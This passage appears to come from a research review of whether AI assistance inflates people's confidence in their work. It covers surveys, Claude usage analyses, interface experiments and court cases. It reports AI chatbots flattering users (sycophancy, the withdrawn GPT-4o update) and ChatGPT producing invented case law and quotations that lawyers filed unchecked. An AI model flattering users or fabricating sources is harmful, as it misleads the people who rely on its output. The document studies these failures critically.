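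In a direct test, people would write something and predict the grade that independent markers would give it. The researchers would then randomly give them balanced comments, only the favourable comments, general praise or no comments, and ask for a new prediction. Comparing favourable comments with general praise would separate the effect of selective evidence from that of validation, as Rathje and colleagues did for politics. The markers would have to grade the work before and after revision, because comments can change the work as well as the writer's opinion of it. If praise raised the average prediction from 60 to 70, the extra confidence would be justified if the revised work earned 70, but the writers would be overestimating their work by 10 points if it still earned 60.

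## Surveys and usage records from everyday work

In experiments, researchers choose the task and usually know the right answer. Surveys and records of chatbot conversations cover people's own work, but seldom include an independent score for it. The main surveys and usage analyses from 2025 and 2026 show when people say they check AI output, how they behave in the chat, and what colleagues think of the result. None measured both how good people thought their AI-assisted work was and how good it was, so they can't show overconfidence directly.

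### Confidence and critical thinking on real tasks

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. They asked each person for three real tasks and kept 936 usable examples. For each task, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that AI could do it, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. Respondents also answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had thought critically, and said yes for about 59% of the examples.

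| Difference between respondents or tasks | Coefficient | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| One point more confidence in AI | −0.69 | 50% lower |
| One point more confidence in doing the task without AI | 0.26 | 30% higher |
| One point more confidence in evaluating the output | 0.31 | 36% higher |
| One standard deviation more tendency to reflect on work | 0.52 | 68% higher |

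For a worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, one more point of confidence in AI is associated with a 43% chance instead, and one more point of confidence in doing the task alone with a 66% chance. The evidence for an association is much stronger for confidence in AI (p < 0.001) than for confidence in doing the task (p = 0.026) or in evaluating the output (p = 0.046).

The result for confidence in AI agrees with Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the survey, though, general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in AI on the particular task. Someone may trust a chatbot with grammar but not with a legal citation.

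Of the 319 respondents, 116 mentioned avoiding bad outcomes as a reason for thinking critically, such as faulty code or, for one pharmacist, a possible suspension. This also fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more wrong answers when they had a reward at stake and received feedback.

The respondents' reasons for not checking the chatbot's answers match Shaw and Nave's experiment less well. Forty-four respondents blamed a lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota. In the experiment, a 30-second limit did not make people follow more wrong answers. But consulting the chatbot used up some of those 30 seconds, whereas at work it may be the quickest way to finish, and checking its answer takes time.

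### Why self-reports are weak evidence about checking

People can't report an error they didn't notice. A worker who skims a memo and misses a false figure may sincerely remember checking it. Self-reports are therefore least reliable when users overlook errors, which are the cases that matter most for automation bias.

Reports of effort are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues asked whether AI had changed how much effort six kinds of thinking took. Where the question applied, respondents reported less effort in 55% of examples for evaluating quality and 79% for organising and summarising ideas. They could have checked less, checked just as thoroughly with AI's help, or only felt that the whole task was easier. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents confused less effort in using AI with less effort in thinking critically, often when they were satisfied with its answer.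 Participants in METR's trial and in Yu and colleagues' experiments misjudged even how much time AI saved, which should be easier to observe than critical thinking.

Respondents who answered "yes" to the question about critical thinking could also have meant different things. When they described what they had done, 114 mentioned comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge, 23 mentioned checking the sources it cited, and another 45 described changing its style. Someone who only made an email sound friendlier could therefore have answered yes without checking any facts. The researchers had also shown everyone examples of critical thinking beforehand, which helped people understand the question but may have suggested that "yes" was the better answer.

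Less critical thinking does not necessarily mean worse work. Fifty-five respondents said they had skipped critical thinking because the task was trivial, and people who know that AI is reliable on a task have good reason to check less. Causation may also run in the other direction, with people losing confidence in the AI after they check its output and find mistakes. Lee and colleagues did not collect the finished work, so they could not tell justified trust from overreliance.

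Surveys disagree on whether AI reduces mental effort. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports for the polling company Gallup that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in mental effort. Lee and colleagues asked about single tasks, while a question about the whole job also covers what people do with the time they save. Someone may put less effort into each memo but write more of them, so their total effort may stay the same.

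### Self-confidence before and after using AI

Lee and colleagues suggest that building workers' expertise, and the self-confidence that comes with it, might improve their critical thinking. The advice-taking experiments by Colombatto and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. Two researchers, Rintel and Tankelevitch, worked on both projects.

In both studies, people who doubted themselves turned to AI more. For example, some of Lee and colleagues' respondents said they accepted AI output by default because they doubted their grammar or their ability to write a legal letter.

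The survey linked high self-confidence to more critical thinking. In the experiments, however, people who relied more on the AI's plan also became more confident in themselves, although most plans written with advice lacked the step that the researchers had deleted. High self-confidence can therefore follow careless copying as well as expertise.

The timing of the questions may explain part of the difference. Colombatto and colleagues asked about confidence before and after each task, while Lee and colleagues asked once, about tasks people had already done with AI. A respondent who gave themselves a 5 may have already known the work well, or may have felt more capable after the AI helped them finish it.

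The studies also measured different outcomes. Lee and colleagues counted reports of critical thinking, while Colombatto and colleagues scored the plans, and more critical thinking does not guarantee a more complete plan. Neither study tested whether raising people's self-confidence would make them check more, and confidence without expertise could lead them to check less.

### Finished-looking output in Claude conversations

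Usage records don't depend on users' memory. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to mark each of 11 behaviours as present or absent in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude had produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table compares these conversations with the rest.

| User's behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
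|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 |

Users gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product, but they questioned the result less. The decreases in questioning are small in percentage points. Their importance depends on how common each behaviour was to begin with, which Anthropic shows only in a chart.

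One explanation is that a polished document looks as if it needs no checking. This would fit evidence reviewed by Koch that longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answers. But people may ask for artifacts when accuracy matters less, as in the design of a web page. They may also check the product outside the chat by running the program, comparing the document with their notes or showing it to a colleague, and the records don't include these checks.

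But checking outside the chat doesn't always find the problem. Perry and colleagues' experiment showed that code can run and pass its author's tests and still be insecure.

Users also refined the work in 85.7% of the recorded conversations instead of accepting the first response. In the law-school experiment, by contrast, most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The results may differ because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which left out people who asked one question and accepted the answer. A multiple-choice problem also gives people less to refine than a report does.

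Refining AI output is different from checking it. A user who asks for a shorter version and then a friendlier one has refined the text twice without questioning its content. Surveys can blur this distinction. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of AI users said they treat AI output as a starting point and not a final answer, which may be true even of people who edit every draft but seldom check its content.

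Users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not. Anthropic advises people to keep the conversation going, but this comparison can't show that continuing makes them more critical. Longer conversations give users more chances to object, and people who care about the result may be more likely both to continue and to object.

Anthropic found similar results on each day of the week and across six languages. This makes a fluke less likely, but the classifier could still have misread users in the same way every day.

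### Conversations in which users hand over judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis, looked for signs that users let Claude decide what to believe, value or do in 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, including purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", the risk that the user would form false beliefs, or adopt values or take actions that were not really their own. The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

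| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments left to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal decisions or actions left to the AI | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Someone who regularly asked Claude what to do about significant decisions counted as a moderate case of leaving actions to the AI. In severe cases, people handed over many decisions in different parts of their lives. In a common pattern, people asked for complete messages to a partner or relative and apparently sent them as written. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

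Sharma and colleagues studied personal beliefs and value-laden choices, using a scale on which help with technical tasks counts as harmless. A programmer who shipped Claude's code unread would not count as a case, so the low rate for software does not mean that programmers check the code. The study therefore provides little evidence about overreliance in professional work.

These ratings also describe a risk, and the researchers could seldom see what happened after a conversation. They found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude.

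The researchers tested the classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a case that humans rated moderate and the classifier rated severe would still count as agreement. The rates for severe cases are therefore less certain than one would expect from a sample of 1.5 million.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments against their own values, but not when they had acted on a false belief. The higher approval agrees with the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies, although users who rate conversations may not be typical. It also means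 that a company can't tell from user ratings whether its chatbot's advice was sound.

In both analyses, Anthropic studied its own product. It chose what to count and used its own models to count it, and outside researchers can't inspect the conversations. However, Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, and Anthropic reported some unflattering results, including a rise in moderate and severe cases in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause of the rise is unknown and may be a change in who gives feedback. Users of other chatbots may behave differently.

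### Colleagues' complaints about "workslop"

Colleagues who receive AI-assisted work may notice faults that its author missed. In August and September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but creates more work for the recipient. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 41% could recall a specific case that had affected their work. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop and that each case took an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with. About half of the recipients saw the sender as less capable and reliable afterwards.

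BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. That total makes sense only if the $186 applies to the roughly 41% who had received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to about $22 million a year. According to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI "workslop" is rotting companies from the inside*, the calculation uses respondents' own estimates of their salaries and lost time.

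BetterUp has a commercial interest in these figures. Its article ends by offering a demonstration of its coaching platform as a remedy, and Robichaux is its chief executive. Recipients also had to guess whether a bad document came from AI, and the published figures include no comparison with bad documents that people wrote themselves.

The survey is even weaker evidence of overconfidence. When asked about the AI-generated work they had sent to colleagues, 53% admitted that at least some of it was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. These people knew the work was poor, and Niederhoffer and colleagues say they sent it mainly because they were overstretched. People who wrongly believed their work was good would not have reported it, so the survey doesn't show how many of them there were.

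People who felt competent and in control of AI tools were half as likely to create workslop, but this finding is hard to interpret for the same reason. They may have done better work or been worse at recognising their own workslop. In the law-school experiments, people who thought they understood AI well tended to overestimate their scores slightly more.

Later surveys also found that AI can move work from the author to the reader. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described having to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or redo work because the sender had not reviewed the material. One objected to colleagues who labelled a document as AI-generated and asked the reader to check it. In an April 2026 survey by the commercial publisher Founder Reports, 45% of US workers said they had fixed or redone a coworker's work that relied too heavily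 on AI. Senders who count only their own time will overestimate how much time AI saves their team.

### Why colleagues' ratings are not a neutral measure

Colleagues may also mark work down just because AI helped with it. In an experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 US knowledge workers judged identical work and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend its author for a prominent project if the author had disclosed using AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by Meyers and colleagues in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. Supervisors trusted employees who had not used AI 68% of the time and those who had used it 24% of the time.

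Recipients who don't know how a colleague used AI may look for signs of human attention in the text, as some respondents in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* did. But a finished document doesn't reliably show how someone made it. Riva and colleagues point out that a strategy draft can be equally good whether its author reworked the AI's proposals or accepted the first one.

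No survey from 2026 seems to have asked workers and their colleagues to rate the same AI-assisted work. If one did, and workers rated their own reports 80 out of 100 on average while colleagues rated them 60, the workers might be overconfident, the colleagues might dislike AI, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to hide the use of AI from the colleagues. They would also have to include reports written without AI, since workers may overrate those just as much.

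## Tested ways of bringing confidence closer to quality

Researchers have tried to reduce overreliance by adding warnings, confidence signals and delays, and by asking users to reflect. Many of these measures made people follow less AI advice, but few clearly made them better at telling good advice from bad. A user who simply trusts a chatbot less will reject more of its mistakes but also more of its correct answers.

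In 2026, the group that had given AI-trained physicians advice with planted errors ran a second trial, testing a nudge on both right and wrong advice to tell better judgment from general distrust. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three. The nudge combined the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Baseline accuracy is the same for every case, so on its own it can only make physicians more or less trusting overall. The signal can show them which recommendations to check, provided that it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. If so, accuracy should rise on the three cases with errors without falling on the other three.

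### Reminders and highlighted words

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of presenting GPT-4o's advice against showing it unaltered. Each of the 400 participants answered two hard law-test questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. On the law-test questions, the researchers made the advice right about half the time.

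One group saw a fixed reminder to verify the information, another saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, and a third got reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table covers the law-test questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Advice | Followed it when it was right | Did not follow it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
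| Unaltered | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting helped people resist wrong advice, and so did leaving the answer unstated. These groups also followed less of the right advice, but that decrease could be due to chance. The trade-off was clearer in the jar task, where leaving the answer unstated raised resistance to unhelpful advice from 15% to 43% but cut the use of helpful advice from 91% to 67%. These figures count any movement towards the AI's estimate as following it.

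Only the reminder improved both figures on the law-test questions. It was also the only change that significantly raised the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, which is the follow rate for right advice divided by the follow rate for wrong advice (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence because it comes from two questions and the researchers tested several measures. The reminder did not significantly improve this ratio on the jars, and none of the changes significantly improved people's final answers on either task. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore a permanent notice.

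Experiments with so much wrong advice also make caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate model. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and the user follows or rejects the AI's advice at the rates in the table. If the AI is right on 50 questions, the user decides correctly whether to follow it 55 times with unaltered advice and 57 times with highlighting. If the AI is right on 90, the user decides correctly 64 times with unaltered advice and 53 times with highlighting.

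Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether these decisions were right. On the law-test questions, it rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly. The reminder group did better in one respect, in that people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong.

The reminder added little reading time, but leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It may also have drawn attention to the wrong places, because a model can have several likely choices for the next word even when only one answer is likely.

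### Wording that matches the model's confidence

A more useful signal would show how likely the whole answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, obtained such estimates from three models. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". They chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

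In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice questions. For the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to start their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed these explanations to 179 people. The explanations came in three lengths, and the shortest gave no reasons.

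People's confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, the effect that Koch cites, but people did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 means guessing, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

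Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match if the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" if it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" if it was above 75%. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

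| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Users' AUC, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Users' AUC, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Users' calibration error, ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Users' calibration error, matched wording | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |

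Matched wording therefore improved discrimination as well as calibration. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings, so the figures somewhat overstate the benefit. But the AUC for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65 when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

Matched wording improved participants' judgment of the AI, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up, ask a colleague or leave the question open.

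The method also has drawbacks. A developer needs access to the model's probabilities and has to prompt it twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. Asking a model to justify doubt can also change what it recommends. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a question about two colliding carts, but when the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it recommended a different, wrong option. And if a model is confident in a wrong answer, wording that matches its confidence will make the answer look reliable.

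### Making people think before they accept

Other researchers have changed when and how people see the AI's advice. In medicine, checklists and pauses before a diagnosis are meant to interrupt quick judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted this idea into what they called cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can accept AI output.

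The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, not an LLM, identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button, depending on their group. The table shows how often people found the ingredient that needed replacing.

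| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong, but people working without AI still did much better on them. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was right on nine of every 12 meals, and the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those nine from about 72% to 67%, which nearly cancelled the gain on the other three. People still rejected the AI's mistakes more selectively than if they had merely distrusted it.

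On these figures, forcing would reduce average accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough because the 5-point loss is small and uncertain. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following a bad suggestion did much more harm than rejecting a good one.

When the AI was wrong, participants also tended to do better with the designs they trusted less and were less keen to use again. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, but this depends on the measure. Those people gained more than the rest when the researchers scored the whole answer, including the replacement ingredient, but both groups gained about equally at finding the ingredient to remove. Accuracy on that part rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

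Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing steps reduced bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered before consulting the AI scored no higher than those who saw its analysis first.

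*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work. The 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans and carried it into the drafts. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

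People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. They also rejected sound work least often, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. But the only significant differences in accuracy and overreliance were between this group and the people who answered the "what if" question. Participants still found the "what if" question more helpful. The researchers detected no difference in mental effort across the four groups.

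It is unclear whether looking for assumptions was better than doing nothing. A simple comparison found no significant difference from the control group. In a model that adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the assumptions group had 55% lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. But the model ranks the four groups in the opposite order from the raw results, and it also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors. It may therefore have been set up by mistake to predict inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, in which case its result would mean that the exercise helped.

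Dropout also complicates the comparison. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the least patient people dropped out of the assumptions group, those who remained would look more careful even if the exercise had no effect.

### Explaining an answer back

General training in how to evaluate AI did not protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial, so it may help to build reflection into the task. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested this with 85 students and recent graduates. Participants used a chatbot running Llama 4 Maverick to learn a university-level concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. They then rated their understanding of each and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

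The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary chatbot or one of three modified versions. The "future-self" version prompted users to explain its answer in their own words and gave them feedback. The "contrastive" version presented counterarguments and common misconceptions. The "guided hints" version broke the problem into steps and withheld the solution at first.

With the ordinary chatbot, people rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but earned an average grade of only 1.90 out of 3. With the future-self version, the average rating was lower, at 4.32, and the average grade was higher, at 2.36. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that this version brought perceived and actual understanding closest together. Both differences are encouraging, but people rated their understanding rather than predicting their grade, so the figures can't show exactly how overconfident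 anyone was. The difference in grades was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073), and the paper reports no test of how closely ratings matched grades.

Guided hints had the strongest effect on learning. People who used them scored 45% higher on the coin puzzle than people who used the ordinary chatbot (about 2 points out of 4, compared with 1.4; p = 0.002).

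It is less clear whether the future-self version takes users more effort or time. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe it as more demanding, and some users said in interviews that they had to think harder, but reported workload did not differ significantly between the four chatbots. They also write that its users finished the concept task faster than those with the ordinary chatbot, but the signs in their statistical tables suggest these users took longer.

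The experiment can't isolate the effect of explaining an answer back. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, all three special versions offered summaries and quizzes, and their answers were shorter. Any of these features could have improved understanding or shown people what they didn't know. The differences between the special versions are also uncertain because there were only about 21 people per chatbot.

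### Feedback on how people use AI

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment and immediate feedback on each answer helped people reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. In an August 2026 experiment on fractions, Maier and colleagues instead gave people feedback on how they were using the AI, which offered guidance by default and gave a complete solution only on request.

After each problem, an LLM wrote some participants a short message. It described how much of the work they had handed over to the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on later problems. It did not tell them to use the assistant less. The researchers also tested a reward, both alone and combined with these messages. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked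 for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full solution.

| | Problems on which people requested the full solution | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

The two feedback groups together scored about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for the two AI groups without feedback. The researchers had predicted fewer requests for full solutions and better scores, and one-sided tests supported both predictions (p = 0.026 and p = 0.030). The evidence for better scores is tentative, because their two-sided confidence interval includes no effect. The feedback groups also scored about the same as people who had practised without AI, so the messages may mainly have prevented a loss from practising with AI.

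The feedback seems to have worked by discouraging repeated requests for full solutions. About as many people asked for at least one full solution with the feedback alone as with no intervention (38% and 39%). But after requesting one, people who received feedback asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those who received no feedback. The reward made people less likely to ask for any kind of help, but did not significantly reduce requests for full solutions or improve test scores.

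Maier and colleagues detected no improvement in how well people predicted their test scores or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Each person answered only six test questions, so the study could have missed a modest improvement in the second measure. Still, people can apparently learn to use AI in a way that helps them practise without getting better at judging their own performance.

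### Changing the chatbot

Developers can also change what the chatbot tells people. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic than its older ones. But Anthropic's figures measure how often the models flatter users, not whether users judge their own work more accurately as a result.

The closest evidence about users comes from experiments that changed a chatbot's instructions. Disagreeable chatbots made people less certain of their political views, and Naveed and Fain's "objective" chatbot seemed to have a similar effect. Neither team measured whether the remaining confidence was justified, so these experiments don't show that reducing sycophancy makes users better calibrated.

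Praising less often would not necessarily make praise more informative. Suppose a developer halves both rates in the earlier example, so that the chatbot praises 45% of good drafts and 40% of bad ones. Praise still raises a writer's confidence that a draft is good only from 50% to 53%, and a lack of praise lowers that confidence only to 48%. A developer who tracked only the total amount of praise could report a large improvement, even though writers would learn almost nothing more about their drafts. To make praise more informative, the developer would have to cut it by a larger proportion for bad drafts than for good ones.

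Reducing flattery would also not fix explanations that sound more certain than the model's confidence justifies. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their preferences may lead models to write convincingly even when an answer is doubtful. Alternatively, once a model has selected an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer, making the explanation one-sided. The researchers tested neither idea. If the first is right, developers would need to change how they reward explanations. If the second is right, estimating the model's confidence before it starts explaining, as the researchers did in their simulation, might help more.

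## Checking AI-assisted work in professional settings

It is hard to match people's confidence to the quality of their work, so organisations usually rely on someone checking the work before it goes out. The best-documented failures of these checks are in court filings, because judges make lawyers explain what went wrong. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 legal cases involving AI-invented material by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

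### Five signatures on one brief

In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas described in unusual detail a lawyer's failure to check AI output (*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc*, 2026). Lexos had sued Overstock over patents on changing the appearance of a website's cursor. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had worked from an incomplete definition of "cursor image". A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience drafted Lexos's reply. After his first draft, he asked ChatGPT for case law that fitted the facts. For the second, he told it to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, with supporting cases. He put the results into the brief without checking them, and Lexos filed it on 7 July 2025 with five lawyers' signatures.

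Overstock's lawyers found the errors, and the court later listed 11 problem passages. One cited a nonexistent case with the case number of a Social Security appeal that the same judge had handled. Most of the others cited real cases but contained made-up quotations or misstated the rulings. In one of those cases, the appeal court had actually upheld a decision to exclude expert evidence that was based on a wrong definition.

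The court ordered everyone who had signed to explain themselves under penalty of perjury.

| Signer | Part in the brief | Why they did not check the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Wrote it with ChatGPT's help | Meant to, but either thought he had done it or was too distracted by a family medical emergency |
| Associate | Added exhibit numbers and fixed small typing errors | Nobody expected a junior lawyer to review a senior lawyer's case law |
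| Senior counsel | None | Was working on another motion, then went on holiday, and never read it |
| Lead attorney | None | Never read it |
| Local counsel | Read it and filed it | Nothing looked suspicious, and he relied on the drafters |

The local counsel's account is the most useful for understanding automation bias. He had noticed an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, looked up the case and corrected it. The invented material had no such visible flaw, so he had no reason to look anything up.

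The drafter had also asked for an order that reached the conclusion he wanted. As in Batista and Griffiths' model, examples chosen to fit a belief are weak evidence for it, however convincing they seem.

The court held that none of the five could delegate the duty to check. It fined the drafter $5,000 and the lead attorney and senior counsel $3,000 each, but imposed no further sanction on the associate because his superiors had put him in an untenable position.

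### A correction that kept the false law

In a Delaware case, a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief, which he filed in January 2026. The other side reported invented citations, quotations and legal claims, and he filed a corrected version the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) found that he had removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements. He had initially attributed the failure to fix these errors to a paralegal's review.

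Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool. He gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but excused the firm because of these safeguards. It did not order him to take more training because he had already taken several courses and helped to run the firm's own.

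### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had commissioned the report from Deloitte under a A$440,000 contract. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and a revised version published in October disclosed the use of GPT-4o.

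Deloitte's authors and reviewers should have opened the references, and the department could have sampled them before publication. The revised report does not explain who checked what, so the reason for the failure is less clear than in the Lexos case. Rudge caught the errors because he knew the field well enough to find the references implausible. The department said the recommendations had not changed, but the invented sources made it harder for readers to judge whether the evidence supported them.

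Hale (2026) reported in June that KPMG, like Deloitte, had published a report containing invented material (*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*).

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents professionals file, so researchers can't calculate how often professionals file invented material. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and does not try to track all fake citations or all use of AI. When the list had 719 cases, Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) noted that this could be a tiny share of US litigation, but that courts may also miss cases.

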